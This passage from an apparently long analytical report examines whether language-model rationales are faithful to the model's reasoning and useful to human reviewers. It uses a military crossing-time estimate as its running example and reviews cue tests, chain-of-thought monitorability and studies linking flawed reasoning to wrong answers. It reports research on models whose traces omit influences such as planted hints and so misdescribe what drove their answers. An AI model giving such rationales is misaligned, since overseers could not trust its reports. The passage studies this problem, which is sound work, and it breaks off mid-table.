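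Failing the test is not conclusive either. Lanham and colleagues note that a trace the model did not use may still describe its reasoning correctly. They had no independent way to observe that reasoning, so they could not say how much weight each test deserves.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A third approach treats an explanation as a claim about what the model would do in other cases. If an explanation gives a patient's age as the reason for a diagnosis, reading it should help someone predict the model's diagnosis for a younger patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

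The model under test answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar case from the same data, usually one that differs in no more than two details. An observer, here another language model, sees the original question and answer and predicts the tested model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues used five observers and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas.

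Explanations from every model helped. They raised the observers' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because an observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who goes from 70 to 79 percent, for instance, gains 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. On this measure, the models' explanations scored between 11.0 and 36.5 percent.

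The researchers also showed the observers explanations from other models that had given the same answer to the same question. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, so the test measures more than good writing. A model's own explanation seems to contain some information about that model that an outsider could not supply. This counts against the strong view that such explanations are only guesses at what would sound reasonable.

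Some explanations misled the observers. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

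This test's results depend on which altered questions the researcher chooses. Suppose the observer reads the crossing rationale and has to predict the estimate for a reserve 90 km away. The observer divides 90 by 15, adds two hours of preparation, and predicts eight hours. That prediction will probably be right, so the rationale will look faithful. But if the altered prompt leaves out the line about the commander, the observer will still predict six hours, and the model's estimate will be five. Only the second question shows that the rationale omitted the line's effect, and a researcher will think to ask it only if they already suspect the line matters.

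Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models by rewarding traces that let an observer predict the model's other answers. The training improved the observer's score by about 35 points for planted cues, but improved accuracy by only about 2 points for more general changes to the question. It also failed to carry over from cues that recommend an answer to cues that advise against one. A model that does well on cue tests after such training may therefore be only slightly more transparent about everything else. The training aimed to make the trace report the cue, not to stop the model from relying on it.

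### Disputes over what the tests measure

Some researchers think cue tests set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as proof that a trace is unfaithful. A network's computation may not translate neatly into a sequence of sentences, so a trace can omit one influence and still be faithful about the rest. This is a reasonable objection to calling the whole rationale unfaithful, but it is less useful to a reviewer when the omitted influence produced the figure the decision depends on.

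In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR accepts that readers cannot take everything in a trace at face value, but reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough for developers to monitor their models in practice. It prefers to think of a trace as a scratchpad that a model can use to plan or keep track of many steps, and considers complete faithfulness a higher standard than most safety work needs.

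The argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing things down. Planning to move three battalions over two bridges may be such a task, and the trace could show a good deal about how the model reached its plan. Raising a preparation time from one hour to two requires no written working, so the influence that worries the reviewer could easily be absent from a scratchpad. Developers also cannot assume that traces will stay as informative as they are now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

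Models' answers are unstable, which complicates an officer's reruns and is one reason Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise tests that alter the input. This instability also affects the cue studies. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some of the answers he counted as moved may have switched to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. In those cases, there was no influence to disclose in the trace. Harmless control edits would help estimate how often this happens.

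Their other objection is that a model may ignore the altered text and answer from what it learned in training. Models have still classified the sentiment of a passage after researchers removed every word that expressed any. Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise that this can itself be evidence, because if an explanation cites certain words and the answer stays the same when they are removed, the explanation is wrong about them. They also warn that unnatural edits may make a model refuse to answer, and that artificial test questions may contain patterns a model can exploit. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this by drawing their altered cases from real data.

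Mayne and colleagues also argue that cue tests lose their value as models improve. A capable model may stop following crude hints, which leaves researchers no changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores a hint attributed to a fictitious professor could still be swayed by a commander's preference.

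Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on a model's internal states as it wrote its trace, and compared it with other methods on five sets of traces labelled faithful or unfaithful. They averaged each method's accuracy on faithful traces and on unfaithful ones, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen3, their classifier averaged 0.75. The method Lanham and colleagues used, cutting the trace short, averaged about 0.61. A language model judging the traces by reading them averaged about 0.58, and did worse than guessing on one of the five sets.

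That last judge was in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the text, and it could barely distinguish faithful traces from unfaithful ones. The scores are only as reliable as the labels, which are affected by the disagreements about what counts as faithful. The better method also needs access to the model's internal states, which a headquarters using a commercial chatbot does not have.

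*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on the subject and found that about 21.7 percent nevertheless treated the trace as an explanation in a way that would fail if the trace were unfaithful. A staff that wants to know how its own product performs will find little published evidence. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include any in its frontier safety reports.

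## How much a coherent rationale should change the reviewer's mind

The reviewer of the crossing estimate has redone the sum and found no fault in the rationale. The more often a wrong estimate would have come with a rationale he found just as good, the less this should raise his confidence in the estimate of six hours.

### What a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule sets out how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the estimate is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

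odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a rationale that passes the reviewer's check is the pass rate among right estimates divided by the pass rate among wrong ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the estimate is right unchanged, and the further the ratio is above 1, the more a pass raises those odds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of a model's estimates are right, and that the reviewer passes the rationales for 95 percent of the right estimates and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Before the check, the odds that an estimate is right are 70/30, or 2.33. If the rationale passes, the likelihood ratio is 95/85, or 1.12, which raises the odds to 2.61 and the probability to about 72 percent, a gain of two percentage points. If the rationale fails, the ratio is 5/15, because 5 percent of right estimates and 15 percent of wrong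 ones fail. The odds then drop to 0.78 and the probability to about 44 percent.

Compare a check that doesn't use the rationale, such as an analyst's own calculation of the arrival time from intelligence records. Suppose that 90 percent of right estimates and 30 percent of wrong ones pass it. The ratio is 3, and a pass lifts 70 percent to 87.5. With 1,000 drafts, the two checks would give these results:

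| Result of the check | Right estimates | Wrong estimates | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale passes | 665 | 255 | 72% |
| Rationale fails | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| Outside check passes | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| Outside check fails | 70 | 210 | 25% |

A rationale that passes the reviewer's reading is weak evidence that the estimate is right, while one that fails is fairly strong evidence that it is wrong. Rationales pass for 95 percent of right estimates and 85 percent of wrong ones, so the reviewer would expect a pass either way. But they fail for 15 percent of wrong estimates and only 5 percent of right ones, which makes a failure three times as common among wrong estimates. Failures are also rare. The probability that an estimate is right must still average 70 percent across all drafts, so a small rise for the 920 that pass balances a large fall for the 80 that fail.

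More polished rationales would not make a pass much more informative. If every right estimate had a rationale that passed, but 85 percent of the wrong ones still passed too, a pass would raise the probability that an estimate is right from 70 percent to only 73. The reviewer would gain more by catching more of the wrong estimates. If he passed half of them instead of 85 percent, a pass would raise that probability to 82 percent. A second reader of the same text also adds little. Even if the readings were independent, it would take about ten passes at a likelihood ratio of 1.12 to match a single pass at a ratio of 3, and they would not be independent, since a rationale that convinces one officer will often convince the next.

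Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure the value of information by how much it improves the decisions of someone who makes the best possible use of it. Suppose the reviewer scores a point for each right estimate he approves and each wrong one he sends back. If he approves all 1,000 drafts unread, he scores 700. If he follows the rationale check, he scores 710, because he stops 45 wrong estimates but also 35 right ones. With the outside check, he would score 840. The value of a check also depends on how sure the commander wants to be. If he wants to be 80 percent sure before crossing, the rationale check doesn't help him, because estimates that pass it are right 72 percent of the time and those that fail it are right 44 percent of the time.

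### A sceptical argument in three steps

The invented pass rates build in a pessimistic assumption, which is that most wrong estimates come with rationales good enough to pass. A sceptic would defend it like this:

1. A language model can write a coherent rationale for almost any answer.
2. Rationales for right and wrong estimates therefore pass about equally often.
3. A pass therefore tells the reviewer almost nothing about whether the estimate is right.

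The last step is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the argument depends on whether the first claim is true and whether the second follows from it.

Good evidence supports a version of the first claim. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 commonsense questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write arguments for and against both the correct answer and a wrong one. They point out that any answer that is neither certain nor impossible leaves room for argument. A dropped glass will probably break, but it could bounce if it lands on a trampoline. An argument of this kind draws attention to a circumstance that would make the answer true, but adds no evidence that the circumstance exists.

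The model cannot argue for everything, though. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked models to defend wrong answers, including wrong labels for pairs of sentences. When the first sentence clearly implied the second, they found it almost impossible for a person or a model to argue logically that the two contradicted each other. They therefore had the models defend "neutral" instead, and for commonsense questions they chose wrong answers only slightly worse than the right ones.

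The crossing estimate has similar limits. If the march takes four hours, a model can justify an arrival after five, six or seven hours by giving the reserve one, two or three hours to prepare. It cannot justify an arrival after thirty minutes, because the reserve would have to cover 60 km at 120 km/h. Nobody has established the preparation time, so a rationale can use whatever value the answer requires. The sceptic's first claim is therefore most likely to hold for answers that differ only in such a figure. In the crossing example, these are also the answers that matter to the commander.

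The second claim does not follow automatically. A model that can defend a wrong answer on request might still write a worse rationale when it makes a mistake unprompted, for instance because the arithmetic error that caused the mistake is still visible. On the other hand, a good case for a wrong answer may tend to be what leads the model to give it.

In Palta and colleagues' experiment, people rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Reading an argument for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point on average. It lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and by 0.44 on general commonsense questions, perhaps because calling an obvious answer "plausible" suggested to readers that it was only plausible. People still rated the right answers higher, but the gap shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the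 social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the others.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured this more directly, using answers that models had chosen themselves. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether each was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the rationale. They then showed raters the rationales and averaged the share of correct verdicts over the four groups, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Weighting the groups equally prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer, which would otherwise give a score of 90 percent with a model that is right 90 percent of the time.

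Three small models scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on mathematics and between 0.63 and 0.69 on factual questions. A rater who was correct 75 percent of the time in every group would have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the invented outside check. At 65 percent, the ratio would be about 1.9, and a pass would raise a probability of 70 percent to 81 percent. These conversions are rough because real drafts do not fall into four equal groups. Still, they suggest that "almost nothing" is too strong for material that a rater can work through.

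Other results in the same study support the sceptic. The most accurate models tended to score lowest, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Training could cause this. Before developers trained Tulu3.1-8B on pairs of answers with the better one marked, its rationales helped raters reject 72 percent of the wrong school-mathematics answers that had fooled them without a rationale, compared with 60 percent afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes all rationales more fluent and so hides signs of error.

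The raters were language models, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with people's. In a small test with 19 students, accuracy was 83.6 percent without rationales and 80.9 percent with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152. The students could solve many of the problems themselves, so they had little to gain from the rationales. The sceptic's second claim is therefore exaggerated, though probably less so for capable models and for questions the reader cannot work out alone.

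### Why it might not matter who wrote the argument

A reviewer can check an argument on its merits, not just notice whether it hangs together, as the sceptic tends to assume. When the reviewer does so, it makes no difference how the writer came to the argument. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not a prime number by multiplying 89 by 97. The proof is equally good whether the writer found the two factors by a systematic search or by a lucky guess, even if the writer lies about which it was.

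A lawyer takes the client's side first and looks for reasons afterwards, so a legal brief is openly a post-hoc explanation. Judges still learn from briefs, and a judge would be wrong to dismiss an argument merely because the client paid for it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply this reasoning to AI. They note, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and justify it by slower reasoning. The justification is unfaithful, but it is good enough for a single decision if the reader can use it to verify the answer.

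On this view, the experiments with planted hints are irrelevant to a reviewer, who wants to know about the enemy. They show that a rationale may misdescribe what caused the model's answer.

The objection holds for one way of reading a rationale. A reviewer can read it as an argument that certain facts about the enemy support an estimate of six hours, and judge it by its premises and logic. He can also read it as an account of how the model used those facts to arrive at six hours, but that account has value only if the rationale is faithful.

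A reviewer can easily slip from checking a rationale as an argument to relying on it as testimony. In the crossing rationale, he can check the distance on a map and the division in his head, but he has nothing to check "two hours to prepare" against. If he accepts that figure because he presumes the system took it from the reports it processed, he is relying on testimony. He may still believe he has checked the argument, since he did check most of it. In the example, the figure came from the line about the commander's preference, so his assumption is false.

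### Where checking the argument works, and where it fails

Checking a rationale on its merits works best when the reviewer can verify every premise and the premises guarantee the conclusion. If the check is free of errors, no wrong estimate can pass, so any estimate that passes is certain to be right. Real checks are imperfect, but if 95 percent of right estimates and only 5 percent of wrong ones passed, a pass would still raise the probability that an estimate is right from 70 percent to about 98 percent.

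Part of the crossing estimate can come close to this standard. Suppose engineers have established that the road allows no more than 15 km/h and that the reserve has no other route. The reserve then cannot arrive in less than four hours, whatever the enemy intends and whatever led the model to that figure. But the friendly crossing takes five hours, so proving this minimum does not settle whether the brigade will be across in time, which also depends on the preparation time.

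A rationale can also mislead when every statement in it is true and checkable. Suppose the intelligence section has records of six moves by the reserve, which took two hours to prepare for each of four moves and less than an hour for each of the other two. The rationale cites only the four slow moves. The reviewer finds that each citation is correct and passes the draft, although the full record would have made him doubt the estimate. Ajwani and colleagues used one model to classify the persuasive techniques in other models' explanations of wrong answers. It found selective evidence in 79 of 100 explanations that GPT-4 had written for commonsense questions. The researchers had told the models writing the explanations to argue strongly and not to admit that other options were possible, so this result does not describe ordinary drafts.

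*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports experiments in which a human judge had to question an AI adviser about a text that the judge could not read. Advisers assigned to the wrong answer quoted passages that supported it and avoided those that would have refuted it. When judges went wrong, by far the most common cause was that they had failed to extract the key evidence from the adviser. Much less often, they had trusted the adviser without plausible evidence. Careful questioning is therefore not enough if the adviser controls what the questioner sees.

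A rationale can also fall short by leaving out the alternatives. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest path from the start. A drawing of a valid path to one exit does not answer the question, because the reader also needs the shortest paths to the other two. They expect that showing all three paths would help people decide and that showing only one would not, but they did not test this.

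The commander's question has the same structure, because it depends on the earliest arrival by any route. Suppose the reserve can also take a 30 km track at 10 km/h. The march then takes three hours, so with two hours of preparation the reserve arrives in five hours. The rationale's calculation for the main road is still correct. The reviewer will find the error only if he checks the map for routes the rationale doesn't mention. In court, the opposing lawyer would point out the track, but no one argues the other side when a single model writes the rationale.

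Even a complete account may leave the reviewer with sound arguments on both sides. The reserve has usually needed two hours, which supports an estimate of six hours in total. It has also been on alert since yesterday, which supports five. Both premises are true, and no calculation determines how much weight each deserves. A model could write a coherent rationale for either estimate, so a reviewer who finds one rationale coherent has learned little about which estimate is right.

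Legal disputes are an extreme example. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on cases in which the judges themselves had disagreed, and counted an answer as right when it favored the party that had won. Two of the three models were right slightly more than half the time, and the third did worse. The models agreed with each other more often than with the courts, so agreement between them is a poor sign that an answer is right. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that hard legal questions have no ground truth to test an answer against. Staff estimates are easier to test, at least after the event, because the enemy will usually arrive at a definite time.

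The difficulty remains when people see the arguments for and against an answer together. When Palta and colleagues tested this, the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers was 0.97 points on the social questions and 1.46 on the others, both well below the gaps without any argument.

### Fok and Weld's thesis and its critics

Fok and Weld propose as a general rule that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. They measure success by "complementary performance", meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They chose this demanding measure because explanations tend to increase trust whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is far better than the person, any explanation that makes the person defer to it will improve the results, even if the person checks nothing.

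Fok and Weld's model case is a simpler maze, where the only question is whether a path to the exit exists. Searching for one takes time, but if the AI highlights a path, a person can trace it in seconds. When answers are this easy to check, even an inaccurate AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80 percent of images correctly and works with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If its explanations let the person recognise perfectly when it is right, the pair will reach 82 percent. Checking an explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, another path may still be valid.

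As evidence, they list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, so the explanation had no clear role.

The pattern is striking but not conclusive. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion. If knowing that an experiment succeeded influenced its label, the rule would be hard to refute. Most of the entries are also about explanations that show how much each input mattered, such as highlighted words or weighted factors. Only seven involve written rationales, and four of those are among the successes.

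More recent work on language models supports the rule. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting rationales in a clearer structure, a more professional style or simpler language did not reliably help raters judge the answers. The raters needed information from outside the rationale. On factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger model had found doubtful raised the scores of all three models tested by 0.03 to 0.09. In an experiment with people, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that source passages and model-written explanations both sped up checking, but the explanations increased reliance on the AI and led to missed errors.

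The rule would give rationales little weight in much of staff work. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's research on groups, between problems with a demonstrably correct answer and judgments that have none. If an answer can be demonstrated, a group member who has it can convince the others, provided they know enough to recognise it. Fok and Weld class predicting whether an offender will commit another crime as a judgment, and predicting what an enemy will do is a similar task. But they allow for partial verification, and think an explanation can be worthwhile if it only makes checking easier. A rationale that gives the number and date of the report behind "two hours" would do this, because the reviewer could look it up in a minute.

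Guo and colleagues reject the rule in its strict form. They begin with a result that seems to go further than Fok and Weld. If an explanation depends only on the facts of the case and the AI's answer, an ideal reasoner who already has both learns nothing from it. But people are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation can help them use facts they have overlooked, even if it verifies nothing. Information about the AI itself can do the same. An officer who hears that the model's timings have often been wrong can rely more on what he knows, although he learns nothing directly about the reserve.

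Guo and colleagues support this by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help, and highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which they could already do well enough, and no type of explanation changed their accuracy by more than a point or two. Guo and colleagues think an explanation has value when it adds something that people's own judgments are missing.

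The hotel experiment is harder to interpret because even highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so some of the improvement may have come from people following the AI more often, as Fok and Weld suspected in such cases. If so, explanations can improve accuracy on a task where the AI is better than the person without helping anyone recognise its mistakes.

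The two positions are closer than they appear. Suppose an officer knows that the reserve went on alert last night but has not thought about what this means for the crossing. When he reads "two hours to prepare", he realises that the enemy's engines may already be running, and he sends the draft back. Guo and colleagues would say that the rationale unlocked something he knew. Fok and Weld could reply that he used his knowledge to check a premise. Either way, he caught the error because he knew about the alert, and a reviewer who did not know would probably have passed the draft.

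## Whether flaws in a rationale go with errors in the answer

Reviewers will tend to distrust an estimate if they find a fault in its rationale and trust it if they don't. This makes sense only if faults are more common in rationales for wrong answers than in those for right ones. The pass rates of 95 and 85 percent in the earlier example were invented, but several studies have looked for faults in rationales for answers known to be right or wrong.

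Answers are wrong more often when the rationale is unsound as an argument, at least where someone can check the steps. There is only weak and inconsistent evidence that they are wrong more often when the rationale is unfaithful to the model's process.

### Unfaithful rationales

There is no strong reason to expect unfaithful rationales to come with wrong answers. An influence that the rationale leaves out, such as the commander's preference, can push the model towards the right answer as well as the wrong one. Cue tests cannot show whether the two go together, because in studies such as Young's every hint pointed to a wrong option, so an answer that followed the hint was wrong whether or not the rationale mentioned it.

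Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared faithfulness with correctness on ordinary questions. They split each trace into steps and had a strong language model mark which earlier steps each one needs as its justification. They then measured how much the tested model's predictions relied on those supporting steps, and how much on other steps that the text does not present as reasons:

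unfaithfulness = reliance on other steps ÷ (reliance on other steps + reliance on supporting steps)

To check the measure, the researchers gave the model an answer that an expert had supposedly endorsed and told it not to mention this. On one set of mathematics problems, the score for the final answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent, so the measure responds to hidden influences.

The unfaithfulness score was a poor guide to errors. Suppose someone picks one wrong and one right answer at random from Qwen3-30B, the largest of the five open models in the study. If unfaithfulness were unrelated to error, the wrong answer's trace would have the higher score half the time, leaving ties aside. It had the higher score in about 59 and 57 percent of pairs on two mathematics sets, but in only 41 percent on questions that require combining facts from several texts. The score for the final step alone showed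 the opposite pattern, with 44 percent on both mathematics sets and 63 percent on the factual questions. A reader would have to know the type of question before deciding whether unfaithfulness was a good or a bad sign. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and error in the four smaller models either. In every model and on every set, however, unfaithfulness in the final step was associated with the model's uncertainty about its answer.

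People who read traces for signs of unfaithfulness found a clearer link with error. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected traces from four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on questions about logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology. Two experts labelled each trace, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

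| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

In Shen and colleagues' data, wrong answers were more than twice as likely as right ones to come with a trace labelled unfaithful. Answers were right 76 percent of the time when the trace was labelled faithful, compared with 48 percent when it was labelled unfaithful. Shen and colleagues themselves emphasise how often correctness and faithfulness diverge.

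The labels may not measure faithfulness. The annotators read the question, the trace and the answer but did not test the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading. The annotators relied on visible signs. The most common was a skipped step, and the next most common was an explanation that dwells on the chosen option and neglects the others. A skipped step is also a gap in the argument, so annotators could label a trace unfaithful because it is unsound.

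Some labels look doubtful even as signs of a hidden process. In one example, the question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. The trace gives the word's origin as the Greek for deep sleep and reaches the right answer, that it never stood for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but many readers would find the argument sound.

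However, the labels reflect more than mistakes. Shen and colleagues also had language models judge the traces. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject, a judge that assessed faithfulness matched the labels better than one that looked for faulty steps. The difficulty of the problems could also explain part of the link between unfaithfulness and error. On the logic questions, the annotators labelled 18 percent of traces for easy problems unfaithful and 38 percent for hard ones, and models get more of the hard problems wrong.

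Labels based on reading the rationales had a stable link with errors in the answers, but the measure that examined the model itself did not. The most likely reason is that the labels partly record whether the reasoning is unsound.

### Faulty steps

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had a panel of four language models look for faulty steps in the reasoning traces of another, Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron attempted the 30 problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics contest, 64 times each and got 1,536 of its 1,920 answers right. The panel received the problem, the trace and the final answer, but not the official solution. Each member listed the defects it found, and for each one had to cite a numbered step, quote the faulty claim and rate the severity. The system then combined the lists.

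Traces that ended in a wrong answer had 4.86 defects on average, against 0.99 for those that ended in a right one. For defects that the panel rated fatal, the averages were 2.31 and 0.17. The panel found at least one defect, not counting those it rated neutral, in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers and 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Only 12 of the 1,043 traces without such a defect had a wrong answer. The probability of a right answer was therefore 99 percent for traces without a defect and 58 percent for traces with one, compared with 80 percent overall.

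Wang and colleagues warn that these defects are the panel's judgments, not established mistakes. Two of their other results suggest that many are real. In one test, people had marked the faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. A similar panel of five models caught 75 percent of those steps, and about 80 percent of the steps it flagged were faulty. Wang and colleagues also had Nemotron retry the 877 problems whose traces the panel had faulted. It got 76 percent right when given the panel's diagnosis and severity ratings, and 71 percent when told only which steps the panel had flagged.

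The panel may also have spotted wrong answers by solving the problems itself. Its instructions ruled out writing a fresh solution, but a model that can work out the answer as it reads will look for a flaw in the rationale when the answers differ. In that case, the result partly measures the panel's mathematical ability. A reviewer who could not have produced the estimate would lack this advantage.

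The panel also found defects in a third of the traces with right answers, and the proportion can be much higher. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) analysed 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics, science and multi-step factual questions. Three language-model judges scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. On this measure, 50 to 69 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model.

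In the paper's example, a model has to find 15 percent of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16. The two errors cancel out, so the answer is right. The same thing happens in one version of the crossing estimate.

Advani calls such reasoning "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong for some of the traces the measure catches. A trace with two steps, one correct and one partly flawed, averages 0.75 and so counts as flawed. The 50 to 69 percent range covers only correct answers, so it cannot show whether flaws go with errors, but it does limit how strongly a flaw can suggest an error. Across the three models, an average of 58 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning. Even if every wrong answer also had flawed reasoning, finding a flaw would lower the probability that an answer is right from 70 percent to about 58 percent.

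If an officer who is unsure about the steps asks the model to check them, the reasoning may get worse. In this study, prompts to critique the reasoning or verify each step lowered its score in 78 percent of the conditions tested, though the result may not hold for larger models.

### An economics exam with an irrelevant passage

A reviewer short of time may confirm only that the reasoning is coherent and leads to the stated answer, without examining each step. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, reports an experiment that bears directly on this kind of check.

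The exam had 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, on topics such as consumer choice, monopoly and bargaining. Each had one verified answer and a full worked solution. Akimitsu made a second version of every problem by adding a passage that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the way to reach it. The passage was typically 37 words in a problem of about 226. Comparing the two versions of a problem therefore isolates the effect of the passage, however hard the problem is.

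Each version appeared in two prompts, one unchanged and one with the added sentence "Provide a complete explanation," for a total of 240 prompts. Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each answered every prompt five times in separate sessions, which produced 45,402 usable responses.

Another model, xAI's Grok 4.3, graded the responses. It had the verified answer and the worked solution, which the models under test never saw. When the prompt asked for an explanation, it gave four marks:

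| Mark | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| The reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| The response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| The answer follows from the reasoning shown (coherence) | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points and correct reasoning by 12. Coherence fell by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. It would have fallen much further if the additional errors had come with incoherent arguments, so most of them must have come with coherent arguments that began from a wrong starting point.

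Akimitsu explains why this happens easily in microeconomics. Before calculating, a solver has to decide what kind of situation the problem describes, for example whether a budget limit restricts the consumer's choice. A misleading passage can cause the solver to get this decision wrong, even if every later line of algebra is correct.

The same thing could happen with the river crossing. Suppose the officer's prompt includes a note that a supply unit in another sector took two hours to load its vehicles, and the model uses that figure as the enemy reserve's preparation time. Adding it to four hours of marching gives six hours, and the sum is as coherent as it would be if the two hours came from good intelligence.

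The averages also limit how much a reader could learn from coherence in this exam. With the passage present, 50.9 percent of the answers were wrong, but only 15.4 percent of the responses failed the coherence mark. Even if every failure belonged to a wrong answer, about 70 percent of the wrong answers would still have passed. In that most favourable case, a pass would raise the probability of a right answer from 49 to 58 percent. If the failures were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, a pass would not change the probability. On the original problems, a pass could raise it from 62 to 72 percent at most.

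Many responses contained an unrequested explanation. The judge found 93 percent of these explanations coherent, but only 56 percent had correct reasoning.

Other surface signs were little help. The models' answers were nearly as consistent across the five attempts with the passage as without it. Models with no separate reasoning mode became slightly more consistent but less accurate when the passage was present, so they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The models also rated the problems with the passage as slightly easier than the originals, although that difference could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points overall but did not detectably reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the passage. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and those without a reasoning mode lost 14, a difference within the margin of error.

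Akimitsu concludes that the response shows no sign of the failure and that detecting it requires something outside the response, such as a verified answer or an independent solver. This is convincing for a reader who checks only coherence, but it goes beyond what the experiment tested. Nobody asked economists to read the responses without the solutions, and a good economist might have noticed that a model was relying on an irrelevant fact.

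The paper also claims that the model faithfully reports the reasoning that the passage diverted, but the experiment did not test this. The written reasoning was wrong in the same, or nearly the same, cases as the answer. However, the model could have reached its answer by a route other than the one it wrote down, so the results are evidence about unsound rationales and do not show how faithful they were.

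### Step checking and coherence checking

Wang and colleagues found that checking a rationale can be very informative, while the economics exam suggests that it can be nearly useless. The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of check. A coherence check tests whether the steps agree with each other and lead to the answer. A step check tests whether each step is true, which requires comparing it with something else, such as a worked solution, a rule of mathematics or a record of what the enemy did.

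If a problem has a definite answer and a wrong answer follows from the reasoning shown, at least one premise or step must be false. A perfect step check would therefore catch every such answer, but a coherence check would catch none, because the answer does follow from the reasoning. This argument is less secure for staff estimates, because their premises usually make the conclusion only probable.

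In the economics exam, the same judge marked each response for correct reasoning and for coherence. The mark for correct reasoning, which the judge needed the worked solution to give, fell almost as far as accuracy did, while the mark for coherence barely changed.

The next table sets the results side by side. The likelihood ratio is for a rationale that passes.

| Check | Who judged | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Likelihood ratio |
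|---|---|---|---|---|
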